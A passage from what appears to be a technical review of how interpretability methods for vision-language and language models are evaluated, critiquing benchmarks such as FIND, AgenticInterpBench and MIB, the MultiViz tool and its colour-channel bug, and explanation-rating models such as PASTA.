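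In a more practical experiment, Rott Shaham and colleagues used a dog-breed classifier whose training pictures linked each breed to a particular background. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to the dog whatever the background. A new classifier trained on those 22 neurons reached 83.7% accuracy on pictures with the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original and 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. This gives some independent support for MAIA's judgements about these neurons, which must have contained useful information even if some of its descriptions were imprecise.

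Researchers still use MAIA. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a shortened version of MAIA's instructions for smaller vision-language models that run locally. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues found that freely available substitutes for GPT-4V were much worse at the task, so the original scores don't automatically apply to MAIA with a different model.

Other studies describe neurons inside complete VLMs, again without a correct label. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts neurons into visual, text and multimodal types, and checks each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) has a model write a description from up to five examples that strongly activate a neuron. The model then judges which new examples fit the description, from a mix of some that activate the neuron and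 some random questions with images. The random examples make this test easy. If a neuron responds to red balls, "toys" might separate its examples from random ones almost as well as "red balls".

Adding attention heatmaps to the examples raised the score in that study by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model had the heatmaps both when it wrote the descriptions and when it judged the examples, so the gain doesn't show that the descriptions improved.

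### FIND: functions with known rules

The idea of testing an agent on artificial components comes from an earlier benchmark, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), in which language models try to work out the rule behind each of more than 2,000 functions by testing inputs. The functions all take numbers or text, and they include mathematical formulas and functions that rearrange the letters of a word. Others imitate a neuron that responds to a topic. For example, the function for road transport returned 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle" and almost zero for "boat". A few have exceptions, such as a function that gives the capital of any country outside South America.

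The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its success rate depended heavily on the scoring method. For the functions on words, the agent wrote a program and a description. The programs reproduced the correct outputs for 23% of these functions. The descriptions scored 82% on a test in which another language model used them to pick the right example out of three, where guessing would score 33%.

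The easier test penalises small errors less, as Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge. If a function reverses a word and then replaces one letter, the description "reverses the word" is often enough to pick the right example. When a rule has an exception, only two of the ten test items involve it, so a description that omits the exception can still lead to the right answer on the other eight. Knowing the rule therefore doesn't guarantee a strict test, and an agent that overlooks exceptions could miss the unusual behaviour an auditor is looking for.

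### Transformers with a known circuit

An artificial neuron isn't part of a network, so testing claims about how components work together requires a complete model with a known circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses models compiled from short programs. A researcher writes each program in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can carry out. A compiler called Tracr then turns the program into the weights of a transformer, so each step of the program has a known place in the network.

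One of these programs calculates, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The network needs two components. An MLP, a block that processes each position separately, marks every "x" with a 1. In the next layer, an attention head, which moves information between positions, averages the marks up to each position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
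| Input | c | x | a |
| Mark from the MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average from the attention head | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average if the first mark is changed to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The last row shows an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a sequence that starts with "x", copies the MLP's activation at position 1, and inserts it into the run on "c x a". If the MLP does what the program specifies, the output must change to 1, 1 and 2/3.

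Compiled weights look very different from those of an ordinary transformer, so the second step, from InterpBench, trains a new network to match the compiled one. Training rewards the network when interchange interventions have the effect expected from the program, and penalises any influence from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights and activations resemble those of naturally trained models, which is why Khan and colleagues call the models "semi-synthetic". The guarantee is weaker than with hand-set weights, because the network follows the program only as closely as training has made it.

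### AgenticInterpBench

Khan and colleagues turned 84 of these models into a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. An agent receives the location of the circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must give each component one of five role tags, describe the component's role in words, and say what task the circuit performs. The benchmark is text-only and has 163 annotated components, with correct answers taken from the RASP programs. It tests whether an agent can explain a circuit but not whether it can find one.

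Khan and colleagues tested an agent called HyVE with four language models. HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. On a small sample, their grades agreed well with those of human judges.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Quality of descriptions (0–1) | Task correctly identified | Ten components in Llama-3-8B: correct, partly correct, wrong |
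|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8, 2, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1, 2, 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6, 3, 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 120 MLPs and 43 attention heads, and the tag counts match these totals exactly if every attention head is an "aggregator" or a "router" and every MLP has one of the other three tags. In that case, an agent that tagged every head "aggregator" and every MLP "mapper" without running any experiments would be right 64% of the time, only three points below Qwen's 67%.

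An agent can also identify the task without understanding the circuit. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same language model, although it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. The descriptions of individual components are a better measure of whether an agent understands the circuit, and the best score on those was 0.59.

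The last column of the table comes from a case study on Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained language model. Other researchers had identified a circuit that the model uses to add three numbers. Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of ten components through their own interventions, then had three people compare the agents' descriptions with these roles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced the best descriptions in the benchmark, got seven of the ten wrong.

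According to Khan and colleagues, Gemini often treated a signal that correlates with the answer as a cause of it. Some late components of Llama-3-8B appear important when a researcher translates their activity directly into likely output words, yet changing them has little effect on the result. The training penalty in InterpBench discourages such misleading components. Ten components from a single circuit are too few to rank the agents reliably, but enough to show that a good score on semi-synthetic circuits may not carry over to a natural one.

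### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits. It is text-only too. Its tasks are arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary".

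The benchmark mostly scores circuits by faithfulness, using the word in a narrower sense than elsewhere. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct answer over an alternative. The experimenter replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit $C$ and measures how much of this preference is left:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the preference of the whole network. Because larger circuits tend to score higher, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at many sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the network's connections, their two scores are

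$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR is high when a method finds the components that help the model answer correctly. CMD is low when the circuits behave like the whole model, including its mistakes.

Neither score requires a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues know the correct circuit only for the sentence-completion task, and only in a model they trained for this purpose with the InterpBench method. For this model they report AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing would give about 0.5. The table shows some of these results beside those for GPT-2 on the same task.

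| Method for finding the circuit | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each connection's activation in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation, activations from an altered input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Fast approximation, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Approximation with integrated gradients at each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

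Replacing each connection in turn gave the best score on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. The two columns come from different models, so they don't prove that faithfulness is a poor guide to the right circuit. But a low CMD on GPT-2 doesn't guarantee that the same method will recover a known circuit.

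The other part of MIB tests whether a method can locate a particular variable inside a model. For addition, Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model stores whether to carry a 1. While the model calculates 17 + 25, they replace the value at the location the method identified with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method located the variable correctly, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

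The best-known methods succeeded in at most 65% of such tests on Llama-3.1. This could mean that the methods failed to find the carry variable, or that Llama-3.1 doesn't add numbers in this way. This is another case of the blame problem, because researchers hypothesized the carrying procedure and nobody built it into the model.

### Circuits in trained vision-language models

Since Lin and colleagues' survey, researchers have proposed circuits for several VLMs. They rely on interventions as evidence for these circuits, because nobody knows the correct ones.

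Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked why VLMs answer questions about a text more accurately than the same questions about an image. They gave three VLMs five tasks, each in an image version and a text version, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. In each case they ranked the model's components with a fast approximation like those in MIB and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

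The circuits for images and text shared only 18% of their components on average. The overlap was 12% for the components that process the question, although the wording of the question was almost the same. Nikankin and colleagues then swapped components between the circuits. Swapping those that process the question had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping those that process the picture or the list reduced it sharply. They conclude that models process questions in much the same way for images and text, and that the accuracy gap comes mainly from how models process the image.

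If this conclusion is right and the model converts the image into a usable form too late, copying its later representation of the image back into earlier layers should improve accuracy. Doing so closed about a third of the accuracy gap on average. This is good evidence that the timing of image processing matters, but it doesn't show that each circuit contains the right components.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined a single VLM, Gemma-3-4B, in more detail. For each of its MLPs, they trained a substitute called a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output using a small number of active features. These features are easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculated how strongly each feature influences later ones for a given image and text, and human experts grouped the features into a circuit. Yang and colleagues report that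 features combining visual and verbal meaning appear only in the higher layers.

To validate their circuits, Yang and colleagues changed the activity of chosen features, or copied part of one circuit into another, to see how the output changed. They say this proves the circuits are causal. However, they ran these experiments on the version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and judged the changes by inspection. The interventions can show that a feature affects that modified model. Whether it plays the same role in the original depends on how well the transcoders imitate the MLPs. They also call human-annotated circuits the most accurate kind available, but nobody can measure that accuracy without a known circuit to compare them with.

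### Whether there is one right circuit

A benchmark that compares a proposed circuit with a single correct one assumes that only one set of components can be right. In trained models, which circuit a researcher finds often depends on the search method. In the MIB results, using the same basic method but replacing activations with averages instead of activations from an altered input raised CMD on GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.29. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which also uses altered inputs and so favours circuits found that way.

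The choice of altered input also matters. In the sentence about Mary and John, an experimenter could swap the two names or replace one of them with a random name. Mueller and colleagues note that a random replacement changes the task to preferring the right name over an unrelated one. Two circuits found with different alterations may therefore differ because they describe how the model does different tasks.

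A single method can also give unstable results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, found that participants improved on MIB's results by combining several methods and by removing components whose contributions were unstable. These steps would help less if each method were already consistent.

Some models also have more than one set of components that can do the same job. In Llama-3-8B, Khan and colleagues found backup attention heads that provide alternative routes for the same information, so removing one route may change little. The exchange experiments by Nikankin and colleagues suggest something similar in VLMs. The image circuit's question-processing components can replace those of the text circuit with little loss, yet they would score very low for overlap if we treated the text circuit's components as the correct answer.

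Planted circuits largely avoid this difficulty because training penalises any contribution from outside the circuit, which discourages backups. This justifies scoring against a single answer, but it also makes the test models simpler than natural ones. A method could do well on them and still identify only one of several routes to the same output in a VLM.

For natural models, it would be more informative to extract the circuit several times, with different prompts, methods and altered inputs, and report how much the results vary. The 18% overlap between image and text circuits would be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between two circuits for the same task in the same modality. If repeated extractions from text alone agreed on 90% of components, the 18% would point to a real difference between modalities, but if they agreed on only 30%, much of the difference could come from the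 extraction method.

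## MultiViz: testing visualisations by what people can do with them

When nobody knows the right explanation of a trained model, researchers can still check whether an explanation helps people with a task. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested a visualisation tool this way. Volunteers used it to predict models' answers, name features inside a model and sort its mistakes by cause. One investigation also uncovered a bug in widely used code.

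### The four stages

Suppose the vision-language model LXMERT answers "red" to the question "what colour is the ball?" MultiViz divides the explanation of that answer into four stages.

The first stage shows importance within each modality by scoring the pixels and the words separately, using LIME, gradients or Shapley values. The second shows cross-modal interactions, such as which parts of the picture interact with the word "ball", using EMAP, DIME or a new method based on second-order gradients.

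The third stage concerns the model's representation, the list of numbers, called features, that enters its last layer. A local analysis highlights the parts of one picture and question that raise a given feature's value. A global analysis finds the items in the dataset that raise it most. If those items all contain questions about colour, a user might name the feature "colour question".

The fourth stage shows how the features lead to a prediction. Liang and colleagues approximate this step with a linear model that has few non-zero weights:

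$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{2N}\lVert M\beta - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert\beta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $M$ holds the features of $N$ examples, $y$ the labels and $\beta$ the weights. The $\lambda_1$ penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the tool can show the five features that contribute most to an answer.

This linear model, which substitutes for the last layer, works poorly for rare answers. VQA 2.0 has over 3,000 possible answers, and setting the weights for a rare one to zero barely affects overall accuracy. For the answer "abstract", every weight was zero, so the five "most important" features were a random selection.

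### The second-order gradient test

A second-order gradient measures whether the output's response to a small change in a word depends on the picture. Liang and colleagues define an interaction between inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

If $f$ is additive, its response to $x_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, so the mixed derivative is zero. For $f = x_1x_2$, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. Liang and colleagues state that second-order gradients are "necessary and sufficient" to recover cross-modal interactions.

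A non-zero mixed derivative does prove that a function is not additive. The converse holds for smooth functions, because the pairwise difference that InterSHAP uses is then the integral of the mixed derivative over a rectangle:

$$f(b_1,b_2) - f(b_1,a_2) - f(a_1,b_2) + f(a_1,a_2) = \int_{a_1}^{b_1}\!\int_{a_2}^{b_2} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_2\,dx_1.$$

If the mixed derivative exists and is zero everywhere, every such difference is zero and the function is additive. A function with a sharp bend can have a zero mixed derivative wherever the derivative exists and still not be additive. One example is $f(x_1,x_2) = \max(0, x_1+x_2)$. If each input is −1 or 1, the output is 2 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the pairwise difference is 2 and the function is not additive. But the function equals $x_1+x_2$ on one side of the line $x_1+x_2=0$ and 0 on the other,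 so the mixed derivative is zero on both sides. The interaction lies entirely on the line, where the derivative doesn't exist, and inputs drawn from a continuous distribution almost never fall exactly there.

This function is a single ReLU unit, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, had already pointed out that networks built from ReLUs have zero second derivatives, so earlier second-order methods find no interactions in them. Their remedy is to replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation:

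$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

With $\beta = 10$, the mixed derivative of the smoothed function is 2.5 on the line but only about 0.00000002 at the point (1, 1). Smoothing therefore makes the interaction detectable near the bend, but a measurement elsewhere can still miss it. Janizek and colleagues deal with this by integrating the second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input. In their example, a network computes XOR and its output is flat around all four inputs. The second derivatives at those inputs are zero, but the path crosses the region where the output changes.

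Later work treats the problem as well known. *SmoothHess* (2023) lists several ways of smoothing a network and proposes one that leaves its architecture unchanged, while *H-Sets* (2026) still replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation. *SmoothHess* also notes that class probabilities have second derivatives even in a ReLU network. However, features that interact in the probabilities may not interact in the logits.

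MultiViz's method can still be useful for transformers despite this flaw, because their attention layers multiply quantities that can come from different modalities. The flaw matters more for simple fusion networks. For a model that predicts the mortality of intensive-care patients from hourly measurements and fixed patient information, Liang and colleagues found second-order gradients of exactly zero. They concluded that its cross-modal interactions were negligible and skipped the second stage. But if the layers that join the two inputs use ReLU, the gradients would be zero no matter how strongly the inputs interact.

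The implementation adds another gap because effects with opposite signs can cancel. A word enters the model as a vector, and MultiViz sums the gradient over the vector's components before differentiating with respect to the pixels. But MultiViz is faster than DIME because it runs the model once, whereas DIME may need up to 10,000 runs.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR scenes, using 52 phrases that each refer to one known object. They ranked the objects by their average second-order gradient per pixel. For MDETR, which answers 99.5% of CLEVR questions correctly, the right object ranked first for 55.8% of phrases and in the top two for 80.7%. They take this as evidence that the method is faithful to MDETR most of the time. For CNN-LSTM-SA, an older network with 68.5% accuracy, the figures were 21.2% and 32.7%. They attribute these lower figures to the network's weaker matching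 of phrases to objects.

MultiViz doesn't compare these figures with random guessing. If scenes contain 3 to 10 objects and each number is equally common, picking at random would rank the right object first about 18% of the time and in the top two about 36% of the time. So the method did clearly better than chance on MDETR but no better than chance on the older network. The older network answers many questions correctly and probably matches some phrases to objects. If it does, the method failed to detect this.

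Results on photographs were also weak. The method matched phrases to the right objects 44% of the time with the model ViLT and 35% with CLIP, against 34% for random matching. CLIP scores a picture and a caption by multiplying their encodings, so it contains cross-modal interactions, but the gradients were too scattered for the method to locate them.

### Predicting the model's answer

The main experiment tests whether people can use an explanation to work out what a model predicted, a task called simulation. Liang and colleagues used three models. LXMERT answered questions from VQA 2.0, a second model assigned film genres from posters and plot summaries (MM-IMDB), and a third classified the sentiment of speakers in video clips as positive or negative (CMU-MOSEI). For each dataset, 15 people with a technical background formed five groups of three. Each group saw a different number of stages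 and predicted the model's output on 20 items. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions and its reported spread.

| What participants saw | VQA 2.0 | MM-IMDB | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance within each modality | 55.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 13.2 | 71.7 ± 17.6 |
| Also cross-modal interactions | 65.0 ± 5.0 | 53.7 ± 7.6 | 76.7 ± 10.4 |
| Also local analysis of features | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 56.7 ± 7.6 | 78.3 ± 2.9 |
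| Also examples that activate the same features | 71.7 ± 15.3 | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Also the prediction weights (all of MultiViz) | 81.7 ± 2.9 | 65.0 ± 5.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

The scores aren't comparable across datasets, because participants chose from up to four answers on VQA 2.0, ten genres on MM-IMDB and two options on CMU-MOSEI. Guessing would give about 25%, 10% and 50% respectively.

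With three people per group, small differences between rows mean little. In the fourth VQA group, the reported mean and spread imply individual scores of 55%, 75% and 85%, so one person did no better than those who saw only the first stage. The overall VQA rise from 55.0% to 81.7% is more convincing, and a longer test with 100 VQA items gave 80% for the full tool. The rise on MM-IMDB, from 50.0% to 65.0%, is much less certain because scores in the first group varied widely.

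The study had no group without explanations. Because the highlights appear on the picture and the question, participants could have answered the question themselves and assumed that the model agreed. This would often work with an accurate model but fail on the model's mistakes, so those items are the most informative. Liang and colleagues say that people could predict the model's output whether or not it was right, but their results table combines the two cases.

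Another problem is that MultiViz builds its explanations around the answer participants have to guess. It selects the features with the most weight for the predicted class, then shows other items that strongly activate them. If a model predicted "positive", those items will probably be clips of people saying positive things. A participant with two options could choose correctly from the tone of the examples without learning how the model handled the original clip. This may be why accuracy on CMU-MOSEI rose from 78.3% to 100% once participants saw similar examples.

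Results from two further VQA groups suggest that the examples accounted for much of people's accuracy there too. People who saw only the examples and prediction weights were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for those who saw the local analysis and the weights.

In the extreme case, an explainer that printed the model's answer in a corner of the picture would let people simulate the model perfectly. Like Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation highlights, it would be useful without being faithful. A stricter test would have people study explanations of some items, then predict the model's answers to new questions without any explanation. The VQA experiment also didn't test second-order gradients, because the tool used DIME to show interactions.

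### Naming features and sorting errors

For two other tasks, Liang and colleagues had no correct answers to compare responses against, so they measured how confident participants were and how much they agreed with each other. They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance. Each group had five people.

| Task | What participants saw | Confidence (1–5) | Agreement |
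|---|---|---|---|
| Name LXMERT features | One item with highlights | 1.74 | 0.18 |
| Name LXMERT features | Also the items with extreme values, without highlights | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| Name LXMERT features | The same items with highlights | 4.50 | 0.69 |
| Sort LXMERT's errors on VQA 2.0 | Question, picture and answers only | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| Sort LXMERT's errors on VQA 2.0 | MultiViz | 4.21 | 0.60 |
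| Sort CNN-LSTM-SA's errors on CLEVR | Question, picture and answers only | 2.72 | 0.05 |
| Sort CNN-LSTM-SA's errors on CLEVR | MultiViz | 4.12 | 0.67 |

In the naming task, participants described 12 features in their own words, and the researchers grouped the 180 descriptions into 29 concepts. With the full display, all five people agreed on seven of the 12 features. For one of these, they saw three questions about what a counter, a countertop and a wall were made of, and all wrote that the feature concerned materials. Without highlights, two of the five named household objects instead.

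But people who see the same evidence can agree on the same wrong answer. If the three items that most activate a feature all show a red ball on grass, five people may all confidently write "ball" even though the feature responds to anything red. Exposing such an error requires changing the picture or using the name to predict the feature's value on new items, as in the MAIA study, but MultiViz's participants did neither.

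If five people give five unrelated names, the display doesn't support a single interpretation, and the agreement score of 0.18 for a lone example is close to that. High agreement is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for a useful display, though it doesn't show that the interpretation is correct.

In the sorting task, participants assigned each mistake to one of three causes: the model failed to recognise something within one modality, failed to connect the words with the right part of the picture, or did both correctly but still drew the wrong conclusion. Everyone who used MultiViz had learned to choose the third cause if the highlights covered the right words and the right object. Shared instructions like these produce agreement whether or not the displays are faithful.

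On CLEVR, participants attributed an average of 6 out of 10 CNN-LSTM-SA errors to a failed connection between words and picture. Liang and colleagues consider this a plausible weakness, since the network combines the modalities late. But participants based their judgement partly on second-order gradients, which had located the right object in this network no more often than chance. They would probably have seen many failed connections even if the network had made the right ones.

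### The swapped colour channels

In the debugging study, the researchers could eventually check part of their diagnosis against the code. They trained a linear model to predict LXMERT's mistakes on VQA 2.0 from the features entering LXMERT's last layer, and picked the five features most strongly associated with errors. Three people inspected these with MultiViz and found that two of the features consistently related to questions about colour. When either the correct answer or LXMERT's answer was "blue", LXMERT was right only 5.5% of the time, and these failures made up 8.8% of all its errors.

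Liang and colleagues then found the cause in the source code. LXMERT takes its image input from an object detector, Faster R-CNN, rather than from raw pixels. In the popular Hugging Face version, the preprocessing code for this detector stored each pixel's colours in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue.

A typical orange has red, green and blue values of 255, 165 and 0. Swapping the red and blue values gives 0, 165 and 255, which is a bright blue. This fits Liang and colleagues' examples, in which LXMERT answered "orange" when the right answer was "blue" and the reverse. The swap would also turn our red ball blue. White, black and grey stay the same because their three values are equal.

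The bug is strong evidence that the two features were related to the model's colour errors. Nobody had planted it, and the evidence for it comes from the code, independently of the visualisations. But the case doesn't show that MultiViz was necessary. A table of accuracy by answer would also have revealed a problem with "blue", and the study doesn't compare MultiViz with such a simple check.

Liang and colleagues also claim that MultiViz isolated the bug to the prediction stage and ruled out problems with perception or cross-modal interaction. The bug's location contradicts this, because the colours were already wrong when the picture reached the detector, before LXMERT had connected the picture with any words or combined any features into an answer. In the study's own scheme, failing to recognise an object's colour is closest to a perception error within one modality.

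The error was wrongly placed in the last stage because the highlights covered the right object and the right words, which made the first two stages look correct. But a highlight shows where the model found relevant information, not which colour it received there, and the user sees the highlights on the original photograph, where the colours are correct. LXMERT may have processed the swapped picture sensibly and answered "blue" because the object it received was blue.

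In a repair experiment, the researchers retrained only the last layer on 500 extra items, chosen because the two colour features had extreme values on them. Accuracy on the blue-related items rose by 30.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points after retraining on randomly chosen items and 2.5 points after retraining on items chosen with two features unrelated to colour. This again confirms that the features carry information about colour. However, the swap affected every picture in the same way, so a last layer can learn to give the swapped colours their correct names even if the fault is elsewhere in the model. The improvement therefore doesn't prove the original claim that the last layer was at fault.

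The VQA simulation study used the same faulty version of LXMERT, and several questions in the study offered colours as the possible answers. Nobody had told the participants that the model they were trying to predict systematically got colours wrong.

### Randomisation checks

Liang and colleagues report that MultiViz passes two sanity checks from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which predates Adebayo's experiments with planted artefacts. The original checks test whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned.

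In the model-randomisation test, the researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compare the heatmaps before and after. In the data-randomisation test, they train a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the heatmaps stay the same, the explainer can't be showing what the network learned about how pictures relate to labels.

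Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which looks convincing although it uses no network. They also warn against judging heatmaps by eye. Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of its scores had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero.

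The checks that MultiViz passed are much looser. For data randomisation, Liang and colleagues observe that a single model's visualisations differ between items and labels, but they didn't shuffle any labels or retrain the model. An edge detector also produces different outlines for different pictures, so it could pass the part of this check that concerns items. For model randomisation, they observe that MultiViz gives different results for two models, such as MDETR and CNN-LSTM-SA. This rules out an explainer that ignores the model completely. But the two models differ in architecture as well as weights, so an explainer that responds only to the architecture would also pass.

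Even the original tests can only rule out bad explainers. For a linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. A faulty explainer that returned the weights in the wrong order would credit each input with the other's influence, but it would usually pass because its output would change whenever the weights changed. Running the original tests on LXMERT would show whether MultiViz depends on the learned weights, but users would need other evidence that it uses those weights correctly.

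### When explanations raise confidence

MultiViz's users became more confident as they saw more, and a later experiment suggests why confidence is a poor measure of success. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that answer a question about a picture and explain the answer in a sentence. The researchers gave the systems some pictures in greyscale, while participants always saw the colour versions and did not know about the change. The set-up resembles the colour bug, except that the researchers introduced this defect on purpose.

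Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. They rated the system from 1 to 5 on whether it could recognise colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. In the greyscale condition, Sieker and colleagues used only items that the system had answered correctly in colour but incorrectly in greyscale, so the missing colour was the likely cause of each mistake. The table shows some of the mean ratings for this condition, without and then with explanations.

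| System and dataset | Recognises colours | Recognises shapes | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, CLEVR-X | 1.69 → 1.93 | 2.08 → 2.95 | 1.68 → 2.13 |
| Uni-NLX, CLEVR-X | 1.84 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.89 | 1.91 → 2.21 |
| NLX-GPT, VQA-X | 1.73 → 2.36 | 2.23 → 2.70 | 1.64 → 1.96 |
| PJ-X, VQA-X | 1.71 → 2.25 | 2.08 → 2.53 | 1.60 → 1.88 |

The colour ratings rose for every system, though they should have fallen or at least stayed the same if the explanations had revealed the defect. The explanations often mentioned colours that the system had never received, as in "large yellow shiny cylinder", presumably because the system could guess them from the question or the context.

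"Illusion" is a strong word for ratings that mostly stayed near 2 out of 5. The higher ratings for shapes may be accurate, since greyscale pictures still show shapes. On CLEVR-X, the gap between the shape and colour ratings also widened, so explanations may have helped participants identify the weakness with colour, but on VQA-X the gap narrowed. Each participant judged a mixture of systems and conditions, which made it hard to learn how any one system behaved. Someone who used a single colour-blind system for a week might well notice the problem.

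The experiment shows that explanations can improve people's opinion of a capability the system lacks, but it concerns generated sentences, so it doesn't show that MultiViz's displays mislead people in the same way. Confidence ratings like those in the naming and sorting tasks can't distinguish this effect from real understanding, whereas simulation at least compares people's predictions with what the model did.

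### Scoring explanations by predicted preference

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers train a model to predict how people would rate an explanation. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues built PASTA, which does this for image classifiers. Twenty-four annotators supplied about 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods. PASTA converts each explanation into a vector with a vision-language model such as CLIP, and a small network predicts the rating from that vector.

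The first question, which Kazmierczak and colleagues use in all their applications, is whether the explanation is consistent with how the annotator would explain the predicted class. Almost by definition, this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

PASTA also predicts these ratings only moderately well. On the first question, the rank correlation between its best version and the annotators' most common rating was 0.50, compared with 0.84 for an individual annotator. The human figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own rating helps determine the most common one. On whether an explanation is easy to understand, the best version reached 0.25 and an individual annotator 0.72.

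One experiment shows what happens when an explainer aims for a high score. RISE, an existing method, covers random parts of a picture and gives each mask a weight according to the classifier's score for the class. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed the weight to

$$w = \lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)S_{\text{class}},$$

where $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted human rating and $S_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's score. At $\lambda = 1$, the classifier's response to the masks no longer matters. In one example, a picture of a building, the PASTA score then rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap highlighted some areas without justification and left out others. In a second example, the PASTA score rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed. Kazmierczak and colleagues themselves warn that optimising for preference alone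 neglects the model's true behaviour.

They recommend using PASTA alongside measures of faithfulness. They report that choosing the highest-scoring explanation for each picture makes explanations easier to interpret without making them less faithful. But the average faithfulness correlation was 0.063 for the chosen explanations and 0.058 across all methods, both so close to zero that there was little faithfulness to lose.

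## Synergistic Faithfulness: ranking explainers on trained vision-language models

Researchers can also rank explainers on a trained model without asking people, by hiding parts of the input and recording how the model's confidence changes. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that the usual tests of this kind fail when a VLM can answer from the text alone. They propose a score, Synergistic Faithfulness, that measures how the effects combine when parts of the picture and the text are hidden together. Methods that follow a model's attention scored higher than two methods designed for VLMs. But redundancy is a problem for the new score too, and they did not validate it on any model whose workings are known.

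### Insertion and deletion tests

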